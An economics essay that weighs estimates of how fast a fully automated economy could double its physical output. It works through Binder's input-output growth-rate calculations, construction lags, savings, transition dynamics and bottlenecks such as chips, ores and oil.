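Davidson and Hadshar use their judgement to lower the doubling time from two years to "roughly 1 year or less". They think that running factories day and night would more than make up for construction time and the cost of the robots. They then suppose that AI control of the equipment could cut the doubling time by a further factor of two to four. Most of the reduction comes from this last assumption, and without it their estimate would be closer to two years. The assumption has little evidence behind it, and better management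 of unchanged equipment seems more likely to bring gains of tens of per cent.

The other method starts with a humanoid robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that matched the best human workers and worked day and night would do work worth about six times as much, or $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in about five months.

But today's price includes only a small charge for the factory. Suppose that $10,000 of the $100,000 pays for buildings and machinery, and the maker spreads their cost over ten years. For the number of robots to double every year, the number of factories must double too, so each factory must earn back its cost in about one year. The charge then rises to $100,000, and the robot costs $190,000. Doubling in five months would be harder still, because workers would have to build each factory in weeks instead of a year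 or two.

For these reasons Davidson and Hadshar raise the estimate to between one and two years. They then lower it to about a year or less, because human thinking might account for half the cost of making a robot and AI would do that thinking almost for free. They put less weight on this method than on the other. In the main text they estimate that the first doublings would take about a year, but in the appendix they conclude with "a few years" and note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years.

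Both methods leave out the capital of the industries that sell manufacturers ore, electricity, transport and buildings. That capital would also have to double, so a better estimate has to include all of it.

### The maximum growth rate in an economy with two industries

Imagine an economy with only a steelworks and a machine factory. Both use the same kind of machine, and neither needs people. In the factory, one machine makes one new machine a year out of ten tonnes of steel. In the steelworks, one machine makes ten tonnes of steel a year from free ore.

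Suppose each machine in a factory can build one new machine a year, but needs another machine in a steelworks to supply it. An economy with 200 machines, split evenly between the two, makes 100 new ones a year. Its stock of machines therefore grows by 50% in that year, although looking only at the factory would suggest that it doubles.

To find the growth rate, call the number of new machines per year *x*. Making them takes *x* machines in the factory and *x* in the steelworks, or 2*x* in total. If the total grows at a rate *g*, the economy has to add *g* × 2*x* machines a year, and it has exactly *x* to add. So

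*x* = *g* × 2*x*, which gives *g* = 1/2

The economy's *maximum growth rate*, the fastest it can expand if it reinvests everything, is 0.5 a year, which doubles its size in about 1.4 years. No other split between the industries can sustain that rate. With 150 machines in the factory and 50 in the steelworks, for instance, the steelworks would make enough steel for only 50 new machines a year, so 100 of the factory's machines would stand idle.

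More generally, if the economy needs *m* machines in use for each new machine it makes per year, and a fraction *d* of them wears out annually, then

*g* = 1/*m* − *d*

The formula makes it easy to see how changes in the economy affect its growth. In the table, the robots are extra machines that both industries need in order to run without people:

| Case | *m* | *g* per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
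| No wear | 2 | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| 10% of machines wear out each year | 2 | 0.40 | 1.7 years |
| Same wear, but machines run twice as many hours | 1 | 0.90 | 0.8 years |
| Same wear and normal hours, and robots add 5% to the machines needed | 2.1 | 0.38 | 1.8 years |
| The same robots cost ten times as much | 3 | 0.23 | 3.0 years |

Running machines for longer hours speeds growth a great deal because each machine makes more before it wears out. Expensive robots hardly slow growth if robots are a small part of the economy's capital. If they cost ten times as much, growth slows by about 40% rather than 90%, because everything else still costs the same.

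### Binder's calculation for the whole economy

Real industries depend on each other. Steelworks need electricity, for example, and power stations need steel. Input-output tables record how much each industry buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s and used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. According to Binder, he was right to within a couple of percentage points. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the maximum growth rate of an economy with many industries, and economists often call this rate the von Neumann growth rate.

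*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies von Neumann's method to the American tables for 2017, the latest detailed set, which cover about 400 industries. The equation has the same logic as the example with steel and machines:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

Here *x* lists how much each industry produces per year. *A* is a table of what each industry uses up to make a dollar of output, such as the steel in a car. *K* is a table of the equipment and buildings each industry has to own, and *D* is a table of what it must spend each year to replace those that wear out. Whatever the industries make beyond *Ax* and *Dx* can go into new capital. A computer searches for the mix of industries that allows the largest *g*.

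Binder took the capital figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis and added roads, water systems and public power plants, because private industry couldn't run without them. That raised the total from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion. He also added two industries to replace human labour. One makes robot bodies at $30,000 each, and each body does the work of about four full-time employees because it works around the clock. The other runs the data centres for the AI that controls the robots and does the office work.

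For the data centres, he used an estimate by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith of how much computing it takes to match a human brain. On that basis, a server that costs $425,000, including its share of the building and cooling, replaces about 130 workers. At $70,000 a year each, those workers would cost $9.1 million, so the server would pay for itself in 17 days. (Binder says about a week.)

The table gives the maximum growth rate per year, with the doubling time in brackets:

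| How hard the equipment works | Free labour | Expected robot and computing costs | Ten times those costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it does today | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) |
| At full capacity during existing shifts | 0.77 (0.90 years) | 0.72 (0.97 years) | 0.42 (1.7 years) |
| Emergency use: day and night, with stops for maintenance | 0.85 (0.81 years) | 0.79 (0.88 years) | 0.46 (1.5 years) |
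| Every hour of the week without a stop | 1.38 (0.50 years) | 1.26 (0.55 years) | 0.69 (1.0 years) |

At a growth rate of 0.56, output rises by 75% in a year, and at 0.79 it more than doubles. Binder expects an automated economy to use its equipment at a level between the emergency level and the theoretical maximum, since robots could change tools and do repairs faster than human crews. He assumes that machines wear out with time, regardless of how heavily they are used. If wear rose with use instead, the growth rate would fall by about 0.025 at emergency use and 0.09 at the maximum.

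The cost of robots has little effect on the growth rate. If all labour were free, with no need to pay for robots and data centres, the rate would rise only from 0.56 to 0.61. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, robot manufacturing is 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%, while construction and machinery together are more than a third.

A tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing has a larger effect, lowering the growth rate by about 40%, from 0.56 to 0.33. This is hard to reconcile with Binder's claim in a later essay that such an increase wouldn't affect growth significantly. The economy would still double in about two years, which is extremely fast by historical standards, but doubling would take nearly twice as long as with the expected costs.

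The tenfold test also does not cover all the uncertainty about computing. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain spans a factor of 10,000. If the central estimate is near the middle, matching a person could take 100 times as much computing as Binder expects. He thinks the requirement is probably lower, because AI systems already do many tasks with less computing than the brain estimate implies, and the cost of running them keeps falling.

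The result doesn't seem to depend on using American data. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries with less detailed tables. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data he distrusts, the rates ranged from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. The rate for the United States was 0.54, slightly below the 0.61 calculated from its more detailed tables. The comparison didn't include China, which makes most of the world's humanoids.

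The American tables are less detailed than they look. They show what each of about 400 industries buys, but the statistics on how much capital each one owns cover only about 70 broader groups, so Binder gives every industry the average of its group. That could make individual industries look faster or slower to expand than they are, but it seems unlikely to change the overall rate several-fold.

### What happens when factories take time to build

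A half-finished factory uses up steel and machinery but makes nothing. This wait matters little in a normal economy, which at 3% annual growth is only about 6% larger by the end of a two-year project. It would matter more in an economy that doubled every ten months, which would grow more than fivefold in that time.

A short formula captures most of the effect. Suppose that an economy's capital can produce new capital at a rate *a* per year, but each addition starts working only after a construction lag. The capital that starts work today left the factories one lag ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of exp(−*g* × lag). So the growth rate is

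*g* = *a* × exp(−*g* × lag)

Since *g* is on both sides, the easiest way to solve for it is to guess and correct. With *a* = 0.8, close to Binder's rate for emergency use, and a lag of half a year, a first guess of *g* = 0.8 makes the right-hand side 0.54. Putting 0.54 back in gives 0.61, and putting in 0.61 gives 0.59, which is very close to the answer.

| Construction lag | *g* per year | Doubling time | Unfinished capital, compared with capital in use |
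|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 10 months | 0% |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 14 months | 35% |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 17 months | 63% |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 22 months | 112% |

Even with a two-year lag, the economy doubles in slightly less than two years, because builders start new projects before earlier ones finish. They start more every month, until the building sites contain more capital than all the working factories. The lag's effect is also partly self-limiting, because the economy loses less growth during each wait when it is growing more slowly.

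The lag in the formula is the average wait between when materials or equipment go into a project and when it opens. Binder puts this at about half the construction time, because a factory's steel frame is tied up from the beginning but the last machine goes in just before the factory opens. A two-year lag would mean four-year projects, which is closer to the time it takes to build a nuclear power station than a car plant.

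His full model has separate lags for buildings and equipment, which make up roughly equal shares of the capital. Most factories take one to two years to build, so their average lag is six months to a year. If the equipment lag is about five weeks, the growth rate at emergency use falls from 0.79 to between 0.59 and 0.66, and the economy doubles in 13 to 14 months. Some specialised equipment takes more than a year to arrive. Raising the equipment lag to six months and the building lag to a year lowers the growth rate to 0.54, and the economy doubles in about 15 months.

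Robots might build faster than people. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could finish a factory in three to six months, but his result doesn't depend on that speed, because even at today's ordinary construction speeds, delays add only a few months to the doubling time.

### What the calculation takes for granted

A forum user who shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That is fair, because the calculation shows what follows if several conditions hold but contains no evidence that they will.

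Full automation is the biggest of these conditions, and today's best robots are still folding laundry and packing boxes. Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Binder argues that they are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. He says they may be right but calls this a claim about technology rather than economics. The disagreement seems to be mostly about whether machines can replace workers. Anyone who accepts that machines can replace workers but still expects 3% growth would need to explain what else would limit production so severely.

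The calculation also holds production methods fixed. The factories of 2017 had aisles, lighting and tools to suit human workers, so an automated economy could probably make things faster with different methods. Better technology could shorten the doubling time further, though scarce minerals, a move away from oil or a shortage of chips could lengthen it.

These growth rates assume an economy that has already shifted to the mix of industries that grows fastest. In the United States, machinery would have to rise from 1.1% of output to 17%, and primary metals from 0.6% to nearly 7%. That shift would take several years. The shortage of precision gears for robots is a problem during this transition. The long-run calculation assumes that the gear industry is already the right size and doubles along with every other industry, but someone would first have to build it up to that size.

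Binder measures doubling in physical output rather than GDP, because prices would change drastically if machines made nearly everything. Most of that output would be machinery, metals, energy and factories, so a household might not notice the first doubling.

Finally, the maximum growth rate requires reinvesting all output, which leaves nothing for people to consume. Binder calculates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. Standard economic models of saving suggest that a society with such high returns would reinvest between half and nearly all of its output, depending mainly on how willing people are to wait for a richer future. But those models describe a single planner in a stable world, and people who feared a war or a catastrophe might prefer to spend now. If they kept consuming four-fifths of output, as they do today, growth at emergency use would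 be at most a fifth of 0.79 a year, and output would take more than four years to double.

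## How long the changeover from today's economy would take

Even if machines could do every job tomorrow, the American economy couldn't double within a year. Much of its output is consumer goods and services, such as restaurant meals and haircuts, and many of its existing facilities, such as bank branches, can't be used to make machinery. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, construction is 4.7% of output but would be 19.5% in the mix of output that grows fastest, and machinery and metals would have to expand even more.

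In the earlier example, the number of machines supplying a steelworks and a machine factory doubles every 1.4 years. If an economy starts with 20 of these machines and 980 others that make only consumer goods, after a year the 20 have become 33, and the total number of machines has grown by 1.3%. The total takes 7.9 years to double. The next two doublings take 2.2 and 1.7 years, because by then most of the machines are the kind that make machines.

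Trammell and Korinek's survey, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, concentrates on long-run effects and leaves aside the changeover from today's economy. Binder has modelled the changeover both with a single equation and industry by industry.

### Growth from a small investment

Suppose investors spend a fixed share *s* of national output *Y* each year on a new sector of robot-staffed factories, which build more robots and more factories. The sector buys what it needs from the ordinary economy and reinvests everything it makes. If its capital *K* can grow by itself at a rate *g*, then

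d*K*/d*t* = *gK* + *sY*

The term *gK* is what the sector adds through its own production, and *sY* is what the investors add. If the sector starts from nothing and the ordinary economy stays the same size, the solution is

*K*(*t*) = (*sY*/*g*) × (*e*^(*gt*) − 1)

Total output has doubled once the new sector produces as much as the old economy. If producing a dollar of output a year takes *k* dollars of capital, that happens when *K* reaches *kY*, after a time

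*T* = (1/*g*) × ln(1 + *gk*/*s*)

About 13% of American output goes into physical capital, including housing, and Binder treats this as roughly the most that investors could divert. At that share, with round values of *g* = 0.6 a year and *k* = 3, the formula gives 4.5 years. If investors put in only 0.1% of output, it gives 12.5 years. Binder's own figures are about five and twelve years.

The investment share matters so little because halving it means the sector has to double only one more time to reach the same size, which takes 1.2 years at this growth rate. Cutting the share from 13% to 0.1% takes about seven halvings, so it adds about eight years. In the United States, 0.1% of output is roughly $30 billion a year, which a few large companies could afford.

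The twelve-year figure is the more reliable of the two, provided the growth rate is right. An investor with 0.1% of national output can probably find enough machine tools for sale. Investors with 13% couldn't, because much of that money now pays for houses, and a company that builds houses can't supply a steel mill. They would also be taking the money that replaces the old economy's worn-out equipment, so the old economy would shrink, contrary to the assumption in the equation.

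### The model with 71 industries

Binder's larger model deals with this by splitting the American economy into 71 industries, using the same 2017 tables as before in a less detailed form. He imagines a planner who decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and where to build more. No industry can make more than its equipment allows, and for every product the planner has to satisfy

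output ≥ use by other industries + consumption + replacement of worn-out capital + new capital

The planner tries to end up with the largest possible economy in the fastest-growing mix of industries. A different goal would hardly change what the planner builds in the early years. A planner who wanted as many shoes as possible in twenty years would spend most of that time building machine tools and power stations, and would switch to shoe factories near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long trip similarly goes out of the way to use a fast road.

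Without further rules, the planner would neglect essential goods that contribute nothing to growth. Binder therefore holds consumption of every product at today's level, so living standards stay the same. He also holds net exports fixed, which prevents the country from importing extra machine tools. A small country could speed up its changeover by buying them abroad, but the world as a whole couldn't.

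Industries in the model grow at such different speeds that there is no single date when the economy doubles. Machinery and primary metals double within months, because the country makes so little of them compared with what fast growth needs. Construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities (electricity, gas and water) are slowest, because they are already a large part of the economy and take a great deal of capital to expand. Binder measures the economy's size by utilities because all production needs energy.

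The table shows how many years after full automation utilities reach each size:

| Output of utilities | Free labour, today's operating hours | Robots and computing at expected cost, today's hours | Same cost, running day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 5.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |

Paying for robots and computing delays the first doubling by only about two months, while running equipment day and night brings it forward by almost two years. Some of that gain requires no new construction. American utilities use about 73% of their capacity, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, so existing power stations could supply more as soon as there was demand for it at all hours. By the third doubling, the economy is growing at nearly its maximum rate.

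Utilities are a cautious measure. Machinery and metals grow much earlier, and they are a better guide to how many robots or weapons a country could make. In the model with round-the-clock operation, there are more than 20 million robots by about the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth. The early part of that growth is near the faster end of what Denain and Rivière consider plausible, and the supply of precision gears would have to expand rapidly to support it.

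Converting existing buildings and machines hardly speeds up the changeover. The United States has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, but much of this is housing, offices, shops and hospitals. Even when Binder assumes the planner can recover an unrealistically large part of their value, the first doubling comes at most a few months sooner. People are still using most of these assets, and houses are poorly suited to being factories. The planner also wouldn't want to close the car industry, since motor vehicles rise from 1.8% of output to 6.2% in the fastest-growing mix.

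### Adding construction time and consumption

So far, every new factory has started work the moment somebody paid for it. Binder adds a construction lag and limits the share of output that the economy can save, which here means invest instead of consume. If consumption would otherwise fall below today's level, the economy saves less. The table gives the years to the first doubling of utilities, followed by the extra years to the second, with equipment running day and night:

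| Share of output saved | No lag | Six-month lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as possible | 2.4, then 1.4 | 4.1, then 1.9 | 5.6, then 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.6, then 1.9 | 4.3, then 2.3 | 5.8, then 2.6 |
| 30% | 3.8, then 2.8 | 5.3, then 3.2 | 6.7, then more than 3.3 |

Binder thinks the first doubling of the energy supply would most plausibly take four to five years. If half of output is saved and the lag is six months, the second takes about 2.3 years, roughly half as long as the first. If later doublings also took 2.3 years, the country would have about eleven times today's energy supply ten years after full automation.

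A six-month lag delays the first doubling by about 1.7 years, more than three times the lag itself. That makes sense if several rounds of building have to follow one another. To build many more power stations, the country first needs more factories for turbines and transformers, and those factories first need more machine tools. The model also starts with no projects under way, so no new capacity opens in the first six months. This is slightly too pessimistic, because a real economy always has some half-built factories.

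But a six-month lag may be too short for the power industry. The lag is an average wait, so six months corresponds to projects that take about a year. A solar farm can go up that fast, but nuclear plants and long transmission lines take much longer. Until robots have shown that they can build faster than people, the one-year column seems a better guide. It puts the first doubling at about six years.

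Saving more than 70% of output brings almost no benefit in the early years, because the country doesn't have enough machine factories to turn the extra savings into machines. This weakens the argument that competition favors countries that save everything. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives an example of two equal-sized countries that already have the right mix of industries, in which the one that saves everything produces twice as much after two years as the one that saves half. During the changeover, however, with a six-month lag, saving everything gets a country to its first doubling only about two months sooner.

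Saving too little would delay the first doubling. If people consumed 80% of output, as they do today, it would take just under six years even with no lag. Binder also tried letting consumption grow at a fixed rate after a one-year wait, which is necessary because several industries now sell everything they can spare to consumers and can't expand while selling more. Even fairly fast growth in consumption then delayed the first doubling only from 2.4 years to about 3.2, again with no lag.

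If consumption stayed fixed instead, the share of output saved would pass 60% by the second year and approach 90% by the fourth. No country would accept that for long. Binder declines to predict how much people would save, but he expects an arms race to raise saving and attractive new products to lower it.

### Where the estimate is too fast

The planner knows from the first day which industries will run short and builds them up in the right order, but real companies have to guess. A machine-tool maker could go bankrupt if it doubled its factory and the boom then collapsed, so many companies would wait for firm orders before expanding, which would delay their customers. Better forecasts from AI could reduce this problem, but nervous lenders would still be unwilling to wait long for repayment.

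Planner models can also produce surprisingly fast growth. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI automation, also relies on a benevolent planner. Its default scenario has the world economy growing 23% in 2027, according to the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, whose hosts could hardly believe it. This is a reason to treat the timing from any planner model as close to a best case. It doesn't show that Binder's model is wrong, because *GATE* differs from it in many other ways.

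Binder also assumes that robots can do every job from the first day and that a mature automated economy is ready to use them. He acknowledges that investors might take time to move their money and that early robot crews might build slowly while they learn. Any skills the robots lack might matter less for the first doubling than for later ones, because people whose jobs had been automated could do the remaining work. But those people would need time to retrain and perhaps move, which the model does not include.

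The model has only 71 industries, so it can also miss a shortage of one product within a large industry, such as precision gears within machinery. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought the most advanced computer chips might delay the whole changeover. Binder doubted it, but accepted that he could have missed a bottleneck "hidden within a larger sector".

The least realistic assumption may be that nobody objects. The planner keeps everyone's consumption steady, but a market wouldn't necessarily do that. Binder himself expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which would at first make physical goods more expensive. Factories might hire more people during the boom, which would help some of those affected. Another reader worried about people who lose well-paid jobs to automation and can't refinance their debts because the rush to invest has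 raised interest rates. Voters in that position would have good reason to demand a slowdown.

Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments would have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion. Such a government could more easily hold down consumption to increase saving, but the planner's results suggest that raising the saving rate above about 50% gains little. It would probably benefit more from being able to override local objections to power lines and mines.

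### Where the estimate is too slow

Economies would start to change before full automation arrived. If AI had already been directing human workers and companies had been buying robots for several years, the machinery and power industries would be larger when full automation began than they are now. Even if output had only tripled by then, rather than rising tenfold as in *The Industrial Explosion*, much of the work that Binder's planner has to do would already be done, provided that some of the extra output went into machine tools and power stations instead of consumer goods.

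In the model, production methods also remain designed around people. A mine, for instance, still pays for lunches, managers' offices and truck cabs after the people have gone. *The AI Industrial Explosion* predicts that an automated economy would drop these costs. Most of the savings would come as companies replaced old mines and factories with ones designed for machines, so they would speed up the later doublings more than the first.

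Most of the reasons for delay, by contrast, apply to the first few years, when companies are still guessing, workers are retraining and governments are deciding what to allow. The first doubling could easily take longer than Binder's four to five years, and an early shift towards robots and power stations is the most likely way to keep it within that range. His result that the second doubling takes about half as long is more reliable, because it depends mainly on the economy having already built the industries it lacked.

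## What could slow the growth or stop it

An economy that has built all the machine factories and power stations it needs could still run short of something it can't produce quickly, such as human skill, advanced computer chips or cheap oil. A shortage can delay fast growth, slow it down or stop it at a certain size. Suppose an automated economy would otherwise grow at a continuous rate of 0.6 a year, starting from a size of 1:

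| | Size after 5 years | Size after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacle | 20 | 400 |
| Growth starts two years late | 6 | 120 |
| Growth is only 0.4 a year | 7 | 55 |
| The economy can't grow beyond 20 | 20 | 20 |

After five years, the delay and the slower growth rate have nearly the same effect, and the ceiling has had none. After ten years, the ceiling has the largest effect, and the economy that started late is more than twice as large as the one that grew more slowly. Slow adoption mostly delays growth, but most of the obstacles below lower the growth rate or impose a ceiling.

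### Tasks that still need people

If a human inspector has to approve every robot a factory makes and can check only 100 a day, the factory can deliver only 100 robots a day, even if its machines could build 10,000. Economists call inputs like the inspector *weak links* or bottlenecks, because the scarcest one limits total output.

Most real shortages are less strict. For example, the factory could build a device that does half of the inspector's checks. The *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of another. At σ = 0, no substitution is possible, and at σ = 1 or above, enough of the other inputs can make up for any shortage.

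Call the input that can't grow *F* and everything else *X*, both measured relative to today, and let *s* be the share of total costs that goes to *F* today. Economists often use the formula

output = [*s* × *F*^ρ + (1 − *s*) × *X*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1. If the fixed input has a 5% share and stays at 1, the formula becomes

output = 1 / (0.05 + 0.95/*X*)

If everything else increases tenfold, output rises to about 6.9 times its original level (1/0.145). A hundredfold increase raises it to 16.8 times. No increase can raise it above 20 times, because 0.95/*X* shrinks towards zero and leaves 1/0.05. The fixed input also gets more expensive, and in the tenfold case its share of costs rises from 5% to 34%.

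The ceiling is (1/*s*)^(σ/(1−σ)), so it depends heavily on σ:

| σ | Output if everything else grows tenfold | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 8.5 | 8,000 |

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review of arguments on both sides, cites estimates between 0.45 and 0.87 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the American economy. With a 5% share, those estimates put the ceiling anywhere from about 12 times to about 500 million times today's output. The formula helps explain how a bottleneck works, but it can't predict where the ceiling is.

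### Why two economists expect very little to happen

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses σ = 0.5 and finds small effects. If machines did all cognitive work with infinite productivity, and that work is a third of the economy, output would rise by only 50%. In the paper's main forecast, automation gradually speeds up growth, but output is only 4% higher by 2040 than if growth had stayed at its current rate, and 19% higher by 2060.

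Jones and Tonetti's forecast depends mostly on how fast automation proceeds. They fit their model to American data since 1950, so in the model people keep doing some essential tasks for many decades. Even in the version where machines eventually do everything and growth explodes, output for the next 75 years looks much the same as in the other versions. The paper is therefore a reason to doubt that full automation will arrive soon, but it has little bearing on how fast an already automated economy could grow.

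The estimates are also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti call their paper very preliminary, and they estimated how much work machines had taken over in the past by asking ChatGPT. When they assume that AI also makes research 25% more productive, the gain after twenty years rises from 4% to 22%.

Slow growth at first wouldn't show that growth will stay slow. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if machines took over tasks at a steady pace, most of the increase in output would come near the end, when the last bottlenecks disappeared.

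### What happens when freed workers move

The ceiling of 20 assumes that the people doing the last 5% of tasks get no help. But if machines did the other 95%, the people who used to do those tasks could join them, and there would be 20 times as many workers for the tasks that remain. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula allows for this. If people still have to do a fraction *f* of all tasks, the ceiling becomes

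(1/*f*)^(1/(1−σ))

With σ = 0.5, output could rise 100-fold if a tenth of tasks stayed human, and 400-fold if a twentieth did.

Binder makes a simpler version of this argument. He says that if one task in 20 still needs people, production can grow twentyfold before it needs more workers. The formula gives the same result for σ = 0, where machines can't make up for missing workers at all. The earlier example reached 20 under different assumptions, allowing some substitution but keeping every worker in the same job. If workers can move between jobs, Binder's figure is cautious, because it allows no substitution.

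The freed workers may not be able to do the remaining jobs. If only one in ten could learn them, the workforce for those jobs would grow 2.9-fold instead of twentyfold. Output would also grow only 2.9-fold if automated work could not substitute for human work. Growth also depends on the share of tasks that stay human. If a quarter did, Binder's method would allow only fourfold growth, or two doublings.

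It also matters which tasks people keep. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people might keep for decades include calming a patient with dementia at night, teaching kindergarten, negotiating a delicate deal and rewiring a renovated building. Only the rewiring has much to do with how fast machines can multiply, and an economy that is mostly putting up new factories can often avoid old buildings. The relevant share of human work is the one in mining, construction and manufacturing, which could be much smaller than the share in the whole economy.

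A few tasks that are hard to automate would therefore limit growth, but probably only at a high level. Twentyfold growth takes more than four doublings, which would give AI developers several years to automate the remaining tasks. The objection that such tasks would limit growth is much stronger if robots still can't do a quarter of heavy industry's work.

### Can chip production double every year?

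Every automated worker needs computing power, so a shortage of chips could hold back robots that are otherwise ready. When a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* worried about advanced chips, Binder (username djbinder) replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that a larger chip industry could make up for their long lead times.

If chip-making capital takes two years on average to become useful and the economy grows at 0.59 a year, the earlier formula for construction lags implies that the chip industry needs about 3.3 times as much capital, finished and unfinished, as it would with no wait. An economy could afford that for one small industry. But the reader doubted that money could expand such a complicated industry that much, and suggested that the shortage might appear only after several doublings.

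A limited supply of chipmaking machines could slow the growth. The most advanced chips require machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes them. TBPN Digest's *Chips or Energy* (2026), a summary of a talk show, puts ASML's output at roughly 50 machines a year, at $350 million each. 2ooks' *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, a set of notes on an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, gives about 70 a year, rising to about 100 by 2030. These numbers are second-hand, but even going from 70 to 100 over four years would mean output doubling roughly every eight years, far slower than every year.

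ASML could presumably expand faster if customers paid enough, and it already plans to add capacity, according to *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence*, an investor newsletter from Capital Regime Intelligence. But its suppliers would have to expand too, and some parts, such as the optics from the German company Zeiss, have few alternatives.

Once a new chip factory is running, it also needs another 12 to 18 months of engineering before most of its chips come out right, according to TBPN Digest. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, a forum post, argues that even a very capable AI couldn't skip this stage. Thousands of steps interact in ways that engineers don't fully understand, so they have to make real chips to find out what goes wrong.

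That argument is strongest for new kinds of chips. Binder assumes that technology stays the same, so companies could copy factories that already work. Copying them would also avoid some of the rising costs described in Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors Moore's Law and Rock's Law* (2025). An advanced chip factory costs over $10 billion, and that cost has tended to double every four years as chips have improved. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, typically spends 30 to 50% of its revenue on new capital, but much of this pays for better chips rather than more of them.

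### How many chips the robots would need

In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most about 100 million simulated workers. The supply of hardware has grown a lot since then. According to 2ooks, ASML will have supplied about 700 of its machines by 2030, enough in theory to make AI chips that draw 200 gigawatts of power.

A server in Binder's calculation draws about 12 kilowatts and, by Carlsmith's central estimate, does as much computing as 30 human brains. At that rate, 200 gigawatts would power nearly 17 million servers, which could control about 500 million robots working around the clock. That is as many robots as Binder's model requires in roughly its first eight years, although other users would want many of the same chips.

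If matching a brain took 100 times as much computing, the same chips could control only five million robots, and the shortage would begin almost at once. Binder accepts that a thousandfold increase in computing costs could slow growth considerably, at least for a while.

Producers can make many of a robot's chips, such as those that control its motors, without ASML's most advanced machines, and they could expand the supply of these older types of chips more easily. A shortage of advanced chips therefore seems more likely to delay the first few doublings than to limit growth permanently. How serious the shortage would be depends more on how efficiently AI uses computing power than on how fast companies can build chip factories.

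### Poorer ores

Davidson and Hadshar leave resource limits out of *The Industrial Explosion* for simplicity. Binder tries to measure these limits by asking how much more equipment mines would need as the best deposits ran out.

Copper is the most important case. The copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% today. When ore contains half as much copper, miners have to dig and crush twice as much rock to get the same amount of metal, which takes roughly twice the equipment. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that copper mining would need 1.4 times as much capital per tonne as today if the economy doubled in size, 2 times as much if it grew fivefold, and 3.3 times as much if it grew tenfold.

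By then the ore would contain only about 0.15% copper. Below about 0.1%, copper atoms are bound within ordinary rock instead of forming separate grains, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Manufacturers would switch to aluminium long before that. An aluminium cable needs a cross-section about 60% larger than a copper cable's to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much, and aluminium is one of the most common elements in the ground.

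Iron matters more to an economy that mostly builds machines, and it is plentiful. The richest ores contain only about twice as much iron as the poorest, so even at ten times today's output, mines would need at most 1.4 times as much capital per tonne. Some metals are much scarcer, such as the dysprosium used in high-temperature magnets. Mining it could require seven times as much capital per tonne if the economy grew tenfold, and cheaper magnets are only about a tenth as strong by the usual measure.

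Binder estimates that poorer ores would together lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year. The table compares this kind of problem with problems in the energy supply. All the rates assume that equipment runs day and night, with no construction lags:

| Change | Growth rate per year | Difference | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | | 11 months |
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines need 5 times the capital | 0.78 | −0.01 | 11 months |
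| Iron and other metal mines need 5 times the capital | 0.75 | −0.04 | 11 months |
| Oil and gas need 2 times the capital | 0.73 | −0.06 | 11 months |
| Oil and gas need 5 times the capital | 0.58 | −0.21 | 14 months |
| Oil and gas need 10 times the capital | 0.41 | −0.38 | 20 months |
| All power is nuclear, at projected 2030 costs | 0.50 | −0.29 | 17 months |
| All power is solar with four-hour batteries, at projected 2030 costs | 0.45 | −0.34 | 18 months |
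| The same at 2023 costs | 0.37 | −0.42 | 22 months |

In his later essay, Binder argues that large increases in mining costs would hardly slow growth because mining is only about 1% of output. The table supports this claim for metals but not for oil and gas.

### Oil would run out first

The world has used about 1,570 billion barrels of oil and could recover about 1,500 billion more. Most of the oil used so far went into things like driving and heating, but Binder estimates that about 500 billion barrels went into building today's factories, roads and machines. An economy that doubled every year would be four times today's size in two years. Building the three additional sets of factories, roads and machines for it would take all the remaining oil, leaving none for vehicles.

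Natural gas would last longer, reaching serious limits only at eight to ten times today's output, and coal would last longer still. But burning that much of either would do enormous damage to the climate. A country that burned them anyway could grow faster than one that didn't. Even if oil and gas needed five times as much capital, Binder's growth rate would be 0.58 with fossil fuels, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 with solar or nuclear power at 2030 costs.

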